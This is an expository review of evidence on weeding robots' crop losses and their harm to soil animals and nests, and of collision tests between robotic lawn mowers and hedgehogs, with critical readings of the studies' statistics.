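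The largest count comes from Finland, where a FarmDroid FD20 weeded part of a two-hectare beet field seven times in 2023. *Assessment of the Performance of a Field Weeding Location-Based Robot Using YOLOv8* (2024) reports plant counts made by a neural network from drone photographs. In early July, there were 5.0 beets per square metre in the robot's part of the field and 5.7 in the part sprayed with herbicide, with wide variation in both. The network found only 1.5 in the unweeded part, where a closed canopy of weeds had smothered or hidden the rest. Using the unweeded part as the baseline in the formula for crop stand loss would therefore show the robot more than tripling the crop.

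The Finnish count is also limited by errors in the network that identified the beets. When the researchers checked it against hand-labelled pictures, it missed almost 5 per cent of the beets, and about 7 per cent of the plants it classified as beets were something else. A robot could therefore kill one beet in fifty without the data clearly showing it, though a loss as large as the W4's would probably have shown. The FarmDroid avoided such a loss by keeping its blades 4 to 5 centimetres away from each beet along the row, but most of the weeds within that distance survived.

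### Four causes of crop loss

Gerhards and colleagues list four ways in which hoeing within the row can destroy a crop plant: the software misclassifies it, the machine guides the tool imprecisely, the seed has moved from its recorded position, or soil buries the plant. These problems need different remedies. More training images, for example, would not prevent soil from burying beets. A count of missing beets does not show which problem caused the losses.

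Gerhards and colleagues suspect that the W4's classifier mistook beets for weeds. They note that neural networks often have trouble classifying plants that have only seed leaves, while studies of plants with their first true leaves report accuracies of 94 to 99 per cent. The losses appeared after the first pass, when the beets were smallest, which fits misclassification but also fits a blade hitting weakly rooted, frost-damaged plants. Telling the two explanations apart would require the robot's pictures and labels for the missing beets, and the paper does not report checking them.

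The 2022 and 2023 trials include a second suspected case, which is no clearer. In their abstract, Gerhards, Spaeth and colleagues attribute the camera-controlled hoe's poor result in maize in 2023 to wrong settings in the software that separates crop from weeds. But the only significant drop in maize density reported in the body of the paper was in 2022. The body also reports that in 2023 maize leaves hid weed seedlings from the camera, which would spare weeds rather than kill maize. Wrong settings may well have destroyed some maize plants, but the paper doesn't establish how many.

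Dense weeds can make this kind of error more likely. In *Field Performance Evaluation Method*, Hemming, de Jong and colleagues tested the Steketee IC, a tractor-mounted hoe, on 48 plots of lettuce. Its software finds the crop mainly by its regular spacing, since lettuces stand 30 centimetres apart while weeds come up anywhere. The researchers expected dense weeds to obscure this pattern, and the hoe did damage more lettuces in the weedier plots. Weeds in those plots were also larger, so their size may have mattered as much as their number. Removing a quarter of the lettuces at random made no difference.

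**Poor tool guidance.** A robot can identify a beet correctly and still cut it. *Informing the operation of intelligent automated intra-row weeding machines* (Mc Collough, Poulsen and Melander, 2024) reports pot experiments in which hoeing harmed young beets only when it came closer than 1 centimetre to their centre. In the German trials, the W4 and the FarmDroid both left an unhoed circle 3 centimetres wide, so the blade's planned path ran 1.5 centimetres from the centre. That leaves half a centimetre for the combined errors of the camera, satellite positioning, timing and steering. The pots also stood still on level ground, and the researchers want field experiments to confirm the distance.

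Sprayers have the same problem on a larger scale. BonnBot-I's spray landed nearly 2 centimetres off centre on about half of the weeds that Ahmadi and colleagues counted as successfully treated. Their count is reasonable because the spray still covered most of each weed. They mention gusts of wind as one cause of the offset, which a classifier cannot correct. The same offset beside a beet could put herbicide on its leaves.

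Of the trials described here, the lettuce trial had the best method for separating bad guidance from bad classification. Hemming and colleagues recorded every command the software sent to the hoeing knives, and fitted sensors to the air cylinders that moved them. The detection was at fault if the software sent a command to close a knife where a lettuce stood, and the mechanics were at fault if it sent a command to open the knife but the knife opened late. Researchers could use the same method on any robot that keeps a log, if they added some sensors.

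**Displaced seed.** The FarmDroid has no classifier, so it relies on each plant coming up where the robot recorded its seed. *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding* (Maritan, Spykman and colleagues, 2025) cites the maker's figure of 8 millimetres for seed placement accuracy. An error of that size exceeds the half-centimetre margin around a beet. A seed can also roll after it lands, and a shoot may grow sideways under a hard surface before it breaks through.

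Mistaking crop plants for weeds did not cause the 31 per cent loss of rapeseed. The soil was so dry after sowing that only 35 per cent of the seeds emerged, and rapeseed plants stand 7 to 12 centimetres apart, closer than beet. Gerhards and colleagues do not say whether displaced seeds, imprecise blades or moving soil caused most of the damage. But the result shows that better plant recognition alone would not make intra-row weeding safe.

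**Soil movement.** A hoe kills weeds partly by covering them with soil and uprooting them, and it can do the same to a small crop plant next to the blade. Kimmel and colleagues thought that crusted topsoil, rather than the classifier, was the most likely reason the Farming GT uprooted beets in the 2024 trials. A crust tends to break into plates, and a plate can take a rooted seedling with it. The trial results give this explanation some support, because robots with moving blades in the row left medium to coarse lumps of soil, while simpler tools left finer particles. The explanation is still an informed guess, as is the opposite judgement about the W4.

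Moving the soil can also save crop plants. Talola, Muurinen and Ekman (2026), in *Field Robotics and Drones*, report that rain sealed the surface of a Finnish clay field in spring 2025 and made it harder for the beets to emerge. The FarmDroid's hoes were fairly effective at breaking the crust. Timing probably determines whether the same pass helps or harms, because a shoot still below the surface benefits more from broken soil than a seedling already rooted in the crust.

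### Why image accuracy does not predict dead plants

Developers usually report how well a classifier does on a set of photographs. In *Application-Specific Evaluation of a Weed-Detection Algorithm for Plant-Specific Spraying*, Ruigrok, van Henten and colleagues (2020) also tested one in the field. Their robot sprayed glyphosate, a herbicide that kills most plants, on potatoes growing among sugar beets. The researchers had planted the potatoes at random to imitate those that sprout from tubers left in the ground after an earlier crop. They evaluated the classifier on eight plots by its results on single pictures, by what the robot would do based on all its pictures of a plant, and by what the robot actually sprayed.

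| Level of evaluation | Potatoes found or sprayed | Beets wrongly marked or sprayed |
|---|---|---|
| Single pictures | 57% | Not measured |
| All pictures of each plant | 83% | 1% |
| Spraying in the field | 96% | 3% |

The robot did better than the first row suggests. It missed many potatoes near the upper edge of the picture, where light leaked under the camera's cover. But the pictures overlapped, so the camera saw each plant up to three times, and one detection was enough to open a nozzle. If the robot had a 57 per cent chance of finding a potato in each of three independent pictures, it would find 1 − 0.43³, or 92 per cent of them. It actually found 83 per cent, partly because a plant that is hard to recognise in one picture is often hard to recognise in the next.

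The same rule also increases the risk to the crop. If the network mistook a beet for a potato in one picture out of a hundred, three independent pictures would raise the beet's risk to almost 3 per cent. If the designers had required two detections out of three, the beet's risk would fall to about 0.03 per cent with the same classifier, but the robot would find only 60 per cent of the potatoes.

Each nozzle sprayed a strip about 10 centimetres wide and opened if any part of a detected potato lay within it. The spray therefore also hit some potatoes that the network had missed, because they grew next to detected ones, and some beets that the network had classified correctly. The experts who inspected the plots attributed half of the sprayed beets to the width of the spray, although that share ranged from none to all of them in individual plots. Nozzles with a narrower spray would have spared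 those beets without any change to the network.

Precision, the share of detections that are correct, was 84 per cent in single pictures, but it is also a poor guide to how many beets the robot kills. Many of the false detections were stones or small weeds. Each false detection lowers precision equally, although spraying a stone only wastes herbicide and spraying a beet kills a crop plant. Ruigrok and colleagues therefore recommend judging a detector by what its mistakes would cause the robot to do. Their own test of this kind left out the width of the spray, so it predicted that 1 per cent of beets would be hit, when 3 per cent were hit in the field.

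### From a beet field to a mixed garden bed

Some of these findings should hold in any soil. A garden seedling is as easy to bury as one on a farm, a soil crust can pull it up in the same way, and a blade passing half a centimetre from its stem will probably injure it. Growth stage matters too, but gardeners seldom have all their plants at the same stage. A bed may hold newly emerged carrots beside lettuces that are ready to cut, so there may be no week when every plant is past its most vulnerable age.

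The methods that kept losses low on farms work less well in flower borders. The FarmDroid protects only the seeds it has sown, the Steketee hoe depends on regular spacing, and the KULT-Vision follows straight rows. A flower border has none of these, so a robot there has to recognise each plant by its appearance. Even in beet fields, this became harder when plants grew together. BonnBot-I's vision system missed 8 per cent of the weeds where only weeds grew, and 20 per cent where they grew among beets.

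A garden also has no fixed list of weeds. Ruigrok and colleagues sprayed potatoes as weeds, but potatoes could be the crop in the next bed. *TS-MAMP* (2026), which describes a low-cost weeding robot in eastern China, reports that its developers had to take 675 new pictures because public collections did not match the local fields. The pictures cover one crop, pak choi, and four weeds, including purslane, which some gardeners grow for salad. A network trained on these pictures could identify purslane correctly and still direct a robot to destroy what the owner had planted.

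Researchers in farm trials also judge losses by a farmer's standards. The designers of the potato sprayer accepted the loss of up to 5 per cent of the beets. The organic growers whom Hemming and colleagues consulted accepted damage to at most 1 per cent of the crop, perhaps because customers buy lettuces one at a time and beets by the tonne. Maritan and colleagues describe a consensus that the FarmDroid does not reduce beet yields through mechanical damage. It could still kill some beets without reducing the yield, because the neighbours of a missing beet have more room and grow larger. Neighbouring plants cannot make up for a dead one in this way in a border of single perennials.

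A loss rate that a farmer would accept can therefore be too high for a household. Suppose a robot has a 3 per cent chance of killing each of 30 different plants in a bed over a season. The expected loss is less than one plant, but the chance of losing at least one is 60 per cent, and the average cannot be used to predict whether it will be a marigold or the thirty-year-old rose. The formula for crop stand loss cannot be used for this either, because it requires an untreated plot with the same plants, which a household does not have.

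## What hoes, sprays and lasers do beyond the target plant

A weeding robot that identifies every plant correctly can still harm its surroundings with its tool. A hoe moves the soil around a weed, a nozzle wets whatever grows or crawls beside the weed, and a laser burns an insect along with the leaf it sits on. Researchers have measured some of this harm in arable fields and laboratory containers, but none of the animal counts that follow comes from a garden.

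### Hoes

Gao and colleagues write that a mechanical weeder kills a plant by cutting its stem in the top layer of soil, pulling it up, burying it, or breaking the contact between its roots and the soil. The weeder therefore disturbs the soil below the surface as well as across it. *Sensing and Perception in Robotic Weeding* describes a robot's rotary weeder that worked 40 millimetres deep.

A robot that hoes everywhere except around its crop disturbs almost the whole bed. With ten beets per square metre and an unhoed circle 3 centimetres wide around each, less than 1 per cent of the ground stays untouched. Accurate steering and timing keep the blade off the beets but do little to protect a beetle, which could be anywhere in the bed.

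The most detailed counts of animals come from trials of tractor-drawn harrows. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Effects of Mechanical Weed Control in Spring Cereals* (2007) covers trials on six farms, where researchers harrowed some plots of spring wheat twice and neighbouring plots four times. After the third harrowing, the plots harrowed only twice held 8.5 predatory spiders and beetles per square metre, and the others held 6.3. After the fourth, the figures were 14.4 and 11.9. Money spiders and one group of rove beetles were affected most. The journal version, *Effects of weed harrowing frequency on beneficial arthropods, plants and crop yield*, by Navntoft, Kristensen and colleagues, reports densities of these groups up to 38 per cent higher in the plots harrowed less often.

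Ground beetles seem to be hardier. The Danish researchers found no significant effect on the two groups they counted. *Assessment of the Biological Control Potential of Common Carabid Beetle Species* reports that no common ground beetle species in Oregon ryegrass responded significantly to disk tilling, which disturbs the soil much more than a weeding hoe does.

When a count falls, some of the missing animals may have walked away rather than died. In a choice experiment in the Danish study, one species of ground beetle avoided harrowed soil and another showed no preference. Thorbek and Bilde (2004) separated deaths from departures in *Reduced numbers of generalist arthropod predators after crop management* by setting closed traps over treated and untreated ground immediately after the machine had passed. Direct deaths reduced the density of spiders and predatory beetles by 25 to 60 per cent,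 and weed harrowing killed as many as ploughing did. Three weeks later the total loss was larger, probably because the disturbed ground suited the survivors less well, but an owner looking at the bed would not see the loss.

There is less evidence on earthworms. *Laser weeding*, a study of couch grass, states that harrow tines harm earthworms living near the surface, but it cites earlier work for this and gives no death rate for a pass with a hoe.

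Ground nests suffered the heaviest measured losses. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, harrows passed over active skylark nests 18 times and destroyed the whole nest in 15 cases. Only 8 of the 63 eggs and chicks survived. One chick was still alive two days after the harrow hit it, but it was dying. Of 116 lapwing eggs, 34 per cent survived. In three cases the parents resumed incubation in a rebuilt nest, and in one of these all three eggs hatched 24 days later. A brood can therefore survive the wrecking of its nest, but someone inspecting the field straight after the machine had passed could not tell whether it would.

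Better weed recognition would not have saved these nests, because a camera system trained on crops and weeds has no class for eggs. The robot would treat a nest between the rows as bare soil.

### Sprays

Some herbicides kill only the tissue they touch, while others travel through the plant to its roots and growing points. A residual herbicide stays in the soil and kills seedlings as they emerge. All of them act on an area around the weed, and the size of that area depends on the nozzle.

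*Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (Rasool, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a sprayer whose nozzles produce an 80-degree fan from a height of 35 centimetres. The fan is about 59 centimetres wide where it lands (2 × 35 × tan 40°). BonnBot-I, the research robot in the Bonn beet trial, sprayed spots 5 centimetres wide.

This width also determines how much herbicide the robot saves compared with spraying the whole field. If weeds grow at random, with λ weeds per square metre, and each burst covers A square metres, then:

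Share of ground sprayed = 1 − e^(−λA)

The table applies this formula to both widths, assuming that the wide nozzle stays open for 30 centimetres of travel.

| Area of one burst | 1 weed per m² | 10 weeds per m² | 100 weeds per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot 5 cm across | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Band 59 cm by 30 cm | 16% | 83% | Nearly 100% |

At ten weeds per square metre and the same dose per sprayed area, the narrow sprayer would save 98 per cent of the herbicide and the wide one 17 per cent, so "spot spraying" can mean a large reduction or a small one. These figures are calculations, not field measurements, and real weeds often grow in clumps, which would increase the saving.

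Spray, like a hoe, can land in the wrong place because the robot keeps moving between detecting a plant and treating it. Rasool and colleagues kept the time from detection to spraying below 250 milliseconds, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second still travels up to 25 centimetres in that time, and its software has to allow for that distance.

Wind moves the spray after it leaves the nozzle, which is called drift. Nozzles produce droplets of many sizes, and the finest stay in the air longest. For very small droplets, falling speed increases with the square of the diameter, so a droplet half as wide falls a quarter as fast and the same breeze carries it four times as far. Lowering the nozzle shortens the fall. Spraying less herbicide leaves less to drift, but each fine droplet still travels just as far.

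In the Northeastern IPM Center's *From Conventional to Connected*, a weed scientist from New Jersey describes the risk to vineyards, blueberries and vegetables near a sprayed field. In a garden, a sensitive plant may be within a metre of the weed. Rasool and colleagues tested their sprayer on 15 potted hibiscus plants indoors, away from the wind, so their results don't estimate drift outdoors.

Herbicide that persists in the soil can harm plants that were not there when the robot sprayed. A residual herbicide applied correctly to a weed in April may kill flower seedlings sown in the same spot in May. *European stakeholders' perspectives on implementation potential of precision weed control* cites a survey that found 76 different pesticide residues in 317 samples of farm topsoil from 11 EU countries. The survey shows that residues are common in farm soil, but it covered all kinds of pesticides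 used in ordinary farming, so it doesn't show how much a spot sprayer would leave behind.

A burst of spray also wets the insects on the weed and on the ground around it. If insects were spread evenly over a bed, the share hit in one pass would roughly equal the share of ground sprayed. Insects that feed or hunt on weeds would be hit more often. Whether this injures them depends on the product and the dose. Rasool and colleagues measured droplets on test paper, not effects on insects.

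### Lasers

A laser kills a weed by heating its growing point, and it affects far less ground than a hoe or a spray. A beam 2 millimetres wide, fired once at each of 150 weeds in a square metre, hits about 0.05 per cent of the ground. It is therefore unlikely to hit a beetle crossing bare soil, but the risk is higher for insects sitting on the weeds, because the robot aims there.

Laser doses well below those that usually kill weed seedlings can kill or deform insects. Andreasen, Vlassi and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the doses reported in their earlier laboratory study, which had been about ten times too high. On the corrected scale, 10 joules per square millimetre usually kills a weed seedling. A dose of 0.80 joules per square millimetre killed almost all the two-spotted ladybirds within 15 days and more than half of the adult mealworm beetles. At 0.016 joules, every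 mealworm pupa still became a beetle, but a third of the beetles had deformed wings or bodies, damage that could not have been seen in the pupae straight after the laser shot.

Soil protected the worms in the same study. The researchers fired laser doses of up to 23.9 joules per square millimetre at the surface of tubes holding small soil worms and found no significant rise in deaths, except at one dose in one of the two species. The correction gives that dose as 23.9 joules per square millimetre in the results and 15.9 in the discussion. Wetter soil might conduct the heat differently.

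In laser-weeding trials that Rutgers researchers have run with Cornell since 2024, crop injury was about 1 per cent in peas and 2 to 3 per cent in spinach and beets (Rutgers, 2026). Laser-weeded spinach often grew larger than sprayed spinach because some of the herbicides stunted the sprayed plants. Ohio Ag Connection reports less than 1 per cent for the same trials, but that figure refers to stunting, and neither source's figures are death rates.

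A smaller trial in maize had a higher injury rate. The robot in *YOLOX-based blue laser weeding robot in corn field* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) injured 9 of 184 seedlings, even though its software drew a protection zone with a radius of 80 millimetres around each maize plant. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 9 per cent. The paper concludes that injury increases on rougher ground, reporting rates of 4.68 per cent on fairly level ground and 5.08 per cent on the roughest. But the robot injured three seedlings at each of the three levels of roughness, and the percentages differ only because the number of seedlings fell from 64 to 61 to 59.

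Zhu and colleagues' explanation of how rough ground spoils the aim is still plausible. When the robot tilts, the camera's height and angle change, so the software matches points in the picture to the wrong places on the ground. Movement during the shot adds to the error. *A novel mechanical-laser collaborative intra-row weeding prototype* describes an earlier device that kept its beam on each weed for 0.64 seconds. A robot driving at 10 centimetres per second covers 6.4 centimetres in that time, so it has to steer the beam backwards to keep it on the weed.

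The robot in Usama, Khan and colleagues (2025), *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism*, avoids this problem by stopping. It then moves the laser directly above the weed and fires for two seconds. Its average aiming error was 1.54 millimetres, and it hit 97 per cent of the weeds it detected. The researchers measured the error from the position the software calculated, so any mistake in that position would add to it.

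### How long a mistake can still be caught

The three tools differ in how much time they leave for a correction.

| Tool | Before contact | Just after | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoe | Stop or lift the blade | Replant an uprooted seedling or uncover a buried one | Crushed eggs and dead animals |
| Spray | Keep the valve closed | Rinse the leaves | Fine droplets carried away by the wind |
| Laser | Keep the beam off | Cut the shot short | A burned growing point or a dead insect |

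A hoe's mistakes are the easiest to notice in time to fix, because an uprooted seedling lies in plain view and may live if someone replants it promptly. A misplaced burst of slow-acting herbicide is harder to catch, because the leaves turn yellow only when it is too late to rinse them. Herbicide in the soil is easier to remedy than herbicide on leaves but harder than an uprooted seedling, since an owner who knew where it had landed could dig out the top layer.

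The 50-watt laser that Andreasen and colleagues used takes about 0.6 seconds to kill a weed seedling. Checking the picture again after 0.2 seconds and stopping the shot might therefore save a wrongly targeted lettuce. It would be too late for most ladybirds, which die from a shot of 0.05 seconds.

The best chance to prevent harm comes before contact, but using it takes time. A robot that stops over each weed can take another picture and check for insects before it fires. Usama and colleagues' machine needed about 87 seconds per metre of row. A hoe towed at several kilometres an hour doesn't pause long enough for this check.

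### Many gentle passes

A robot that does less harm per pass can still do more harm in total if it passes often enough. Suppose a harrow kills 25 per cent of the spiders in a bed in one pass, the lower end of Thorbek and Bilde's range, and a light robot kills 2 per cent per pass. If no spiders arrived or bred in the meantime, the robot would have killed more spiders after 15 passes than the harrow did in one.

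Spiders and beetles do arrive and breed. Between the third and fourth harrowings in Denmark, predator numbers rose by about six per square metre in both sets of plots, despite the extra pass. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found no significant difference between the relative effects of the third and fourth harrowings. This suggests that populations can withstand some repeated disturbance if they have undisturbed ground nearby and time between passes, though a robot that works daily gives them much less time.

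A nest can't recover in the same way, because a single bad pass destroys it. Skylark pairs raised young from 65 per cent of nests in plots harrowed twice and from 28 per cent in plots harrowed four times. The tines caused only part of the difference. Predators also took more nests in the plots harrowed four times, perhaps because the thinner vegetation hid them less well.

Suppose that a light robot has only a 10 per cent chance of destroying a skylark nest on each pass. If it passes daily for 23 days, the period for which the Danish researchers estimated predation on these nests, the nest's chance of surviving the robot is 0.9^23, or about 9 per cent. When a harrow passed over a skylark nest, some of the eggs or chicks survived in 3 of the 18 cases (17 per cent). The robot would therefore do more harm than the harrow over the nesting period, even though each of its passes would do less.

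Timing can matter more than the number of passes. Lapwings nest early, and the first harrowing after the wheat emerged caused 13 of the 16 nest losses attributed to weed harrowing. Skylarks nest later, so the agency concluded that harrowing did them little harm if farmers finished within 35 to 37 days of sowing and never harrowed after 20 May. A robot that weeds all season would work past those cutoffs, even with a light tool.

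Laser weeding also needs repeated rounds, because it works best on weeds with no more than two leaves, and Rutgers reports that new flushes of weeds required several passes during the season. Each pass touches very little ground, but together the passes remove plants that many animals depend on. A robot that cleared every seedling would eliminate this cover even if its laser never hit an insect. In the Danish wheat, predators were more numerous where more weeds grew. After the fourth harrowing, differences in vegetation and location could explain the shortage of rove beetles without any direct effect of the tines. The agency estimated that 15 to 20 grams of weeds per square metre, dry weight, would support a high density of predators in late spring, and that farmers could leave enough weeds for this at a cost of less than €3 per hectare.

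## What robotic mowers do to hedgehogs and other animals

The most detailed evidence of what garden robots do to animals comes from studies of hedgehogs. Hedgehogs, whose numbers are falling in several western European countries, feed on lawns at night, when some owners run their mowers. The biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen led three studies of encounters between hedgehogs and robotic mowers. In two, the researchers drove mowers at dead hedgehogs, and in the third they watched live hedgehogs encounter a mower without blades.

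### Collisions with dead hedgehogs

For *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues tested 18 robotic mower models in 2020 on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rehabilitation centres. They ran each mower at four thawed carcasses, ranging from a juvenile under 200 grams to a large adult. They placed each carcass in three positions: lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to it, and standing upright facing it. That made 12 tests per mower and 216 in all. The mower usually started 3 metres away, far enough to reach full speed with its blades turning, and hit the hedgehog with the centre of its front.

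The researchers gave each test a damage category from 0 to 4, or the letter A if the mower passed over a juvenile without visibly injuring it. The counts below are totals of their results for each model.

| Damage category | What happened | Tests in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mower sensed the hedgehog from a distance and turned away | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | The mower nudged the hedgehog (1) or flipped or partly lifted it (2), then turned away | 107 |
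| 3 | The mower drove onto the hedgehog, but the blades did not break the skin | 28 |
| 4 | The mower drove onto the hedgehog and the blades wounded it | 45 |
| A | The mower drove over a juvenile under 200 grams without visible injury | 36 |

No mower avoided a hedgehog without touching it. Four of the models had ultrasonic sensors, which are meant to detect obstacles by their echoes, and one was listed as having a camera. The camera model wounded the hedgehog in 3 of its 11 tests, excluding one test in category A.

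Rasmussen and colleagues also report that none of the mowers detected the juveniles under 200 grams, but their figures suggest a few exceptions. Gardena's Sileno Life had ten tests in category 1 or 2, but only nine used larger hedgehogs, so it must have bumped into a juvenile at least once and turned away. In two thirds of the tests with juveniles, the mower drove over the animal without cutting it, because the animal was lower than the cutting height.

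That result may understate the risk to juveniles. The researchers had set every mower to its highest cutting position to protect the grass at the test site. Owners who want a shorter lawn set the blades lower, where they might hit a juvenile that fitted under them in the test. The wheels could also injure a live juvenile in ways that would not show on a carcass.

Seven of the models never wounded a hedgehog, while four caused 30 of the 45 injuries. Honda's Miimo HRM 40 Live wounded none in 12 tests, and its HRM 3000 wounded 8 in 9. But causing no injuries in so few tests is weak evidence that a mower is safe. A mower that wounds one hedgehog in five would still have about an 11 per cent chance of wounding none in ten independent tests.

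Category 4 is too broad for judging irreversible harm. It includes a one-centimetre puncture, which a vet can often treat, as well as severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation. Rasmussen and colleagues grouped these injuries because the outcome may depend on details such as the softness of the soil, the height of the grass and how the hedgehog ends up under the blades. They also warn that even a small wound can kill a hedgehog if nobody treats it, because infection may spread through the body or gas may collect under the skin and make the animal swell. When a mower works unattended, whether the harm is reversible depends on somebody finding the hedgehog in time.

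### Detection by touch and from a distance

A mower that detects obstacles by touch can first detect an animal when the front of the mower hits it. Some models have a collision sensor, while others measure the current in the wheel motors, which rises when something blocks the way. If this detection fails, the front rides up over the hedgehog, and a lift or tilt sensor should then stop the blades.

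In the 2020 tests, this second safeguard stopped some mowers' blades "within seconds of contact". A mower moving at 38 centimetres per second covers the length of an adult hedgehog in about 0.6 seconds, so even a one-second stop can come too late. The safeguard also works only if the hedgehog's body lifts the mower, and a small, soft body may not lift it.

In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2023), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues ran a second series of collision tests with 19 models, several of which had been in the first. This time they used coconut matting instead of a lawn, set the blades to each maker's standard height, and placed the hedgehog carcasses in six positions. They tested most mowers on a single carcass each, weighing between 250 and 600 grams, the weight of a young hedgehog that has recently left its mother.

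In one test, a mower turned away before touching the hedgehog. When the researchers repeated the test, it drove onto the animal (category 3). They suspect that in the first test it had reacted to something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test. Seven of the 19 models had ultrasonic sensors or radar, but having a distance sensor did not mean that a mower could detect a hedgehog.

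The risk of injury rose with the hedgehog's body height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell. Height predicted injury better than weight or girth did. A likely explanation is that a very low animal fits under the blades and a tall one blocks the front of the mower firmly enough to trigger a sensor. An animal of medium height is low enough for the front to ride over but tall enough for the blades to reach.

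The figure of 7 centimetres is approximate. The carcasses came in just eight heights, and each mower was usually tested on only one carcass. A dangerous mower tested on a 7-centimetre carcass could therefore shift the peak. The height of the front and blades also varies between models, so the most dangerous body height probably does too.

### Why freezing does not help

Hedgehogs can move fast enough to escape robotic mowers, so the mowers' poor detection would matter less if hedgehogs ran from them. Rasmussen and colleagues give a hedgehog's top speed as 50 metres a minute, and Husqvarna told them that its mowers reach between 21 and 39 metres a minute.

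In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested whether hedgehogs use that speed to escape a mower. The 50 hedgehogs were at a Danish rehabilitation centre and ready for release, and 35 of them were hand-raised juveniles. Each faced a Husqvarna mower twice at night, once with the headlights on and once with them off. The team removed the blades and held the mower on a rope. It approached from 5.75 metres away at 38 centimetres per second, and they stopped it half a metre from the hedgehog, or one metre away for the first ten animals. Most of the hedgehogs had about 14 seconds to leave.

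The hedgehogs ran away in only 15 of the 100 encounters with the mower. In 43, they stood with the snout tucked in, in 20 they stood facing the mower, and in one the hedgehog curled up. In the remaining 21, they stood with the snout or rump at some other angle to the mower.

Standing still can protect a hedgehog from a predator, which may overlook it or be put off by its spines. Neither defence works against a mower, which follows its route regardless. Freezing keeps the hedgehog in the mower's path until contact, when the mower's sensors are least reliable. Hedgehogs moved away in only about one encounter in seven, so designers cannot count on the machine's noise to clear the lawn. Headlights made no clear difference to the hedgehogs' behaviour, so a warning light would probably not solve the problem either.

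The experiment may have exaggerated how often hedgehogs freeze. The handler placed each animal upright with its snout tucked in, so the most common response was to stay in that position. The handler standing beside it and the fence around them could each have discouraged it from running. Because the mower always stopped short, the study cannot show how many hedgehogs would have run in the last second or two, but a mower designer cannot assume that they would.

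Young hedgehogs behaved more boldly than adults in this study, mostly by exposing their snouts instead of tucking them in or running. Their height is also closer to the one at which the collision tests found the greatest risk. They may be bolder because they lack experience, but all the juveniles had grown up in human care, and wild ones may be warier.

The hedgehogs reacted more cautiously in the second encounter than in the first. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that they may learn to avoid mowers after one harmless encounter. But the second test immediately followed the first, so it does not show whether a hedgehog would remember a week later. A hedgehog whose first mower is one of the dangerous models may not survive to learn from the encounter.

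Other animals have the same problem with farm machinery. *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* describes how young hares and roe deer lie low and still in the grass to avoid predators, which raises their risk of being killed by a mower.

### Do blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive protect hedgehogs?

In the first set of collisions, mowers with pivoting blades, a skid plate or front-wheel drive wounded far fewer hedgehogs, so these features seemed to make a mower safer. Pivoting blades fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, whereas fixed blades stay exposed. A skid plate shields the blades from hard objects. The table leaves out tests in category A, and its last column compares only mowers with pivoting blades.

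| Feature | Wounded with the feature | Wounded without it | Wounded without it, pivoting blades only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivoting blades | 18 of 130 (14%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | Not applicable |
| Skid plate | 1 of 38 (3%) | 44 of 142 (31%) | 17 of 92 (18%) |
| Front-wheel drive | 1 of 29 (3%) | 44 of 151 (29%) | 17 of 101 (17%) |

All the mowers with a skid plate or front-wheel drive also had pivoting blades, so part of their advantage may have come from the blades. The difference is smaller when they are compared only with other pivoting-blade mowers (last column). Nearly half of the 17 remaining injuries came from one model, the Honda HRM 3000.

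The effect of the brand is harder to separate from the effects of the features. Every model with a skid plate was a Husqvarna, and every model with front-wheel drive was a Husqvarna or a Gardena, which belongs to the same group. These mowers may have been safer because of more sensitive lift sensors, a different shell or better software. Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the sensitivity of the lift sensors.

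The statistical tests in the first study also treated every collision as independent evidence. But 12 collisions with one Honda show mainly how that Honda behaves, and much less about pivoting blades in general. The study had 180 usable collisions but only 18 models, just three of them with front-wheel drive. Its very small p-values therefore make the findings about mower features look more certain than they are.

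The 2023 study allowed for this by giving each model its own underlying risk of injury, so a feature counted as protective only if the models that had it tended to do better than the others. No feature clearly met this standard. The strongest hint of protection was for front-wheel drive. The estimated odds of injury were about 3.6 times as high with rear-wheel drive, but the margin of error ran from a slight reduction to an eighteenfold increase.

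Rasmussen and colleagues conclude that the features did not affect the probability of injury, which goes further than their data allow. They combined both years' results for some questions, but their analysis of features used only the 147 tests in which they recorded the hedgehog's height. They did not measure height in 2020, so this analysis excluded that year's collisions, including those with the Honda HRM 3000. Only two of the 19 later models had fixed blades. Brand and features also overlapped again, because all the models with skid plates were Husqvarnas.

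The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their abstracts. The first found large differences that may have been due to the mower models rather than the features, and the second tested too few models to confirm or rule out an effect. The evidence is strongest for pivoting blades, because the difference in 2020 was large and there is a plausible mechanism. But they are clearly not enough on their own, since the HRM 3000 had them too.

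Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* still repeats the 2020 finding that pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive significantly increase safety, without mentioning the later result. For a buyer, tests of the particular model are better evidence than a list of features. Gardena's Sileno Life, Husqvarna's Automower 450X and a LandXcape model caused few or no injuries in either year's tests.

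### From the test site to the garden

Collision tests measure how likely a mower is to injure a hedgehog it hits. The risk in a garden also depends on how often the mower hits hedgehogs, which none of the three studies measured. A mower that is less likely to injure a hedgehog in a collision can still injure more of them if it runs when they are active. In an invented example, a mower that runs every night hits 20 hedgehogs a season and wounds 10 per cent of them, which is two a season on average. Another mower runs only by day, hits one hedgehog every five years and wounds 80 per cent of those it hits, which is about one every six years.

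A carcass is also an imperfect substitute for a live animal because it cannot tense its muscles, raise its spines or pull away when touched. The researchers used frozen hedgehogs in 12 of the later tests to check whether firmness mattered. They found no clear difference, but 12 tests could easily miss one. In the first series, the hedgehog lay on its side in two of the three positions, partly to imitate curling up, which only one live hedgehog did. This may not have changed the results much, since the later tests showed little sign that position mattered.

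In both series of tests, every mower approached head-on. In a garden, a mower may instead hit an animal with a corner or a wheel, where its sensors may respond differently, so the staged tests could make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

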